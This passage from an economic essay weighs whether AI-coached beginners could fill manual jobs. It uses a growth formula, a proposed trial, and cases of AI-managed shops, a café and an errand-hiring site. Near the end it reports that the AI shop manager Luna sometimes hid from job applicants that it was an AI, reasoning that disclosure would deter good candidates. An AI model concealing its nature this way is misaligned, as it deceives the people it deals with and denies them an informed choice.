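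This assumes that any worker can do the remaining task, can get to where it is needed and agrees to do it. It also assumes that machines supply 20 times as much of everything else, including physical work. An AI without robots would leave far more tasks to people. If people had to do one task in three, moving every worker to those tasks would triple the labour available for them, and an economy doubling every year would reach that limit after 19 months.

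A short formula allows for workers who stay at home or work badly. Let s be the share of work that needs people, m the share of displaced workers who move into it, and q a newcomer's output as a fraction of an experienced worker's. Output can then grow by a factor of

1 + mq(1−s)/s.

| Share of work that needs people | Everyone moves and works as well as experienced workers | Half move | Half move and are half as productive |
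|---|---|---|---|
| One-twentieth (Binder's example) | 20 | 10.5 | 5.8 |
| One-tenth (Shulman's guess) | 10 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| One-third | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Two-thirds | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.1 |

In the industrial economy Binder describes, roughly one-third of labour needs movement and dexterity. Barnett's analysis for Epoch AI suggests a higher share, since two-thirds of American tasks were not labelled as remote. The higher figure probably overstates the work that would be left for people, because it includes thinking done on site, some of which an AI with a camera could take over.

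Changing jobs would therefore not be enough to produce the tenfold rise that Davidson and Hadshar expect. Each hour of human work would also have to become 3.3 times as productive if people must do a third of the work, or 6.7 times if they must do two-thirds. Coaching, better tools and simpler designs could all help, but these are large gains to expect within a few years.

A threefold rise would still be extraordinary. Spread over ten years, it would mean growth of about 12% a year.

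### How much a coach can replace training

The least certain number in the formula is q, the productivity of a coached beginner. Shulman expects the AI to be a better coach than any human, but in making the argument he cites no experiment in which an AI coached beginners.

An American electrician usually trains for four or five years. Trainees spend part of that time learning regulations, circuit theory and how to recognise faults, knowledge that an AI could supply on the spot. They spend the rest learning to bend conduit, pull cable without damaging it and work safely in a cramped space. Instructions help with these skills, but people acquire them mainly through practice.

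A human beginner has one great advantage over a robot, a working sense of touch, but the AI coach can't feel what the beginner feels. When he reaches under a floor for a damaged cable, the camera shows little, so he has to describe the damage himself, and he may not know the right words.

AI coaching should work best for short, repetitive, visible tasks, such as those on an assembly line. Beginners there can practise one operation hundreds of times a day, and an inspector can catch their mistakes. This suits Shulman's plan, since he wants the labour mostly for building robots. Coaching suits house repairs and care much less, because each job differs and a worker who makes a mistake may electrocute or drop someone.

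A randomised trial could measure q. Researchers would give beginners an unfamiliar job, such as replacing the fan motor in a heat pump, with either an AI coach or an ordinary manual and video. They would then compare both groups with experienced fitters on time, faults and accidents. If the trial lasted several months rather than an afternoon, it would also show whether coached workers learn the trade or stay dependent on the AI.

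### A shop and a café with AI managers

A few businesses already have an AI in charge of human staff. The best known is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that the start-up Andon Labs opened in the spring of 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them jobs after one call of 5 to 15 minutes.

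The shop has lost money, though accounts differ on how much. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) puts the loss at $62,000 in four months and attributes it to poor judgement, including late rent and leave that Luna approved too readily. According to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the budget fell from $100,000 to $60,000 in five months. That $40,000 drop is hard to reconcile with the $62,000 loss unless the larger figure includes costs outside Luna's budget.

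Andon Labs says it never expected a profit. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), published before the shop opened, the company called its agents "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". The agents handled small tasks well but planned badly, and none had made a meaningful profit even with regular help from the company's staff.

Luna's independence is also in doubt. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the AI's voice on Andon Market's website, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day on suppliers, prices and shifts, most of them without human input. But a clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he felt he was almost running the shop himself, while the AI kept a checklist. He sometimes ignores an instruction to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended.

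In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to remove it. The clerk recognized the mistake, but a beginner who relied on Shulman's headset for guidance on electrical work might not notice a similar one.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which an AI called Mona manages, had similar trouble. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. The workers therefore supplied common sense about physical things as well as manual work. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running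 the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

These are two small businesses with few customers, and a café with fewer than ten sales a day would struggle under any manager. Luna also runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. The losses are therefore weak evidence of what a stronger AI could do. The businesses also don't test whether AI coaching helps people do manual work, since their staff could presumably stack shelves and make coffee without it. But they do show a weakness in Shulman's argument as applied to AI of this standard. He assumes that the AI's thinking is excellent and manual labor is in short supply, but Andon Market had enough capable staff and its AI made poor decisions.

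### Hiring people by the errand

AI agents can also hire people for single jobs. RentAHuman, which opened on February 1, 2026, is a website where people list their skills and hourly rates, and AI agents pay them in cryptocurrency. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events as examples of the work.

Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites WIRED's figure of more than 518,000 sign-ups by mid-February. But sign-ups are a poor measure of available workers. When the site claimed over 70,000, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, according to Landes in *Rent-a-Human*.

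Work was much scarcer. Landes counts about 70 AI agents on the site at that stage, or one for every thousand people who had supposedly registered. A $40 job to collect something from a post office drew 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) tried for two days and earned nothing.

That was the site's first month, and the company has since moved on to larger trials. Its entry on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions data collection for robotics firms and a laundromat with an AI manager. The early record suggests that plenty of people will offer to run errands for a machine, but that finding the right person and making sure the job gets done are harder. Errands also need little skill, so even a large market for them would not show that AI can enable a bookkeeper to do an electrician's work.

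### Who would take the jobs

AI is already raising demand for some kinds of manual work. Goldman Sachs estimated in late 2026 that construction work tied to data centres employed 319,000 more people than expected from the trend. These extra jobs are only about 0.2% of American jobs, but they are concentrated in trades such as electrical work, where training new workers takes a long time. The estimate doesn't show where the workers came from, and they may have moved from other building sites.

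Binder expects much more of this if AI becomes able to do all cognitive work. Investors would outbid other customers for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first. More people would probably crowd into factories while the boom lasted. Office workers who had lost their salaries would have a strong reason to join them.

Higher wages quickly attract more workers to jobs that people can learn in a week. Electricians take four years to train, so higher pay would at first mostly move existing electricians to whoever pays most, and additional ones would arrive four years later. In the meantime, data centres would outbid householders, who would have to wait for electrical work. AI coaching would relieve this shortage only if it shortened the training.

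The work would also have to be legal. Many places reserve electrical and gas work for licensed people or those working under them. If the law let one licensed electrician supervise five AI-coached beginners by video, and each worked as well as she did, the six could do six times as much as she could alone. If she had to stand beside a single beginner, they could at most double her output. Governments could relax such rules during a severe shortage, but they would want evidence that the work was safe.

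Age, health and distance would exclude some people. A 60-year-old accountant may be unable to carry radiators upstairs, and a family may not want to move to a mining town. Many who could do the work might prefer a lower-paid indoor job or early retirement.

Working for a machine may deter fewer people than one might expect. The clerk in San Francisco called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own attendance policy. The company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, according to The Next Web.

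But these workers have unusual protection. Andon Labs is their legal employer, guarantees their pay and reviewed the dismissal before carrying it out. Other employers might use an AI manager to monitor every movement and eliminate every pause. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) reports that the dismissal alarmed advocates who fear an age of "robo-bosses". Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, on the grounds that this would "likely deter good applicants". Shulman's headset would be more intrusive than anything at Andon Market, because it would direct a worker's hands all day. People might accept that for a few months while they learned a trade, and for longer if the pay were high enough.
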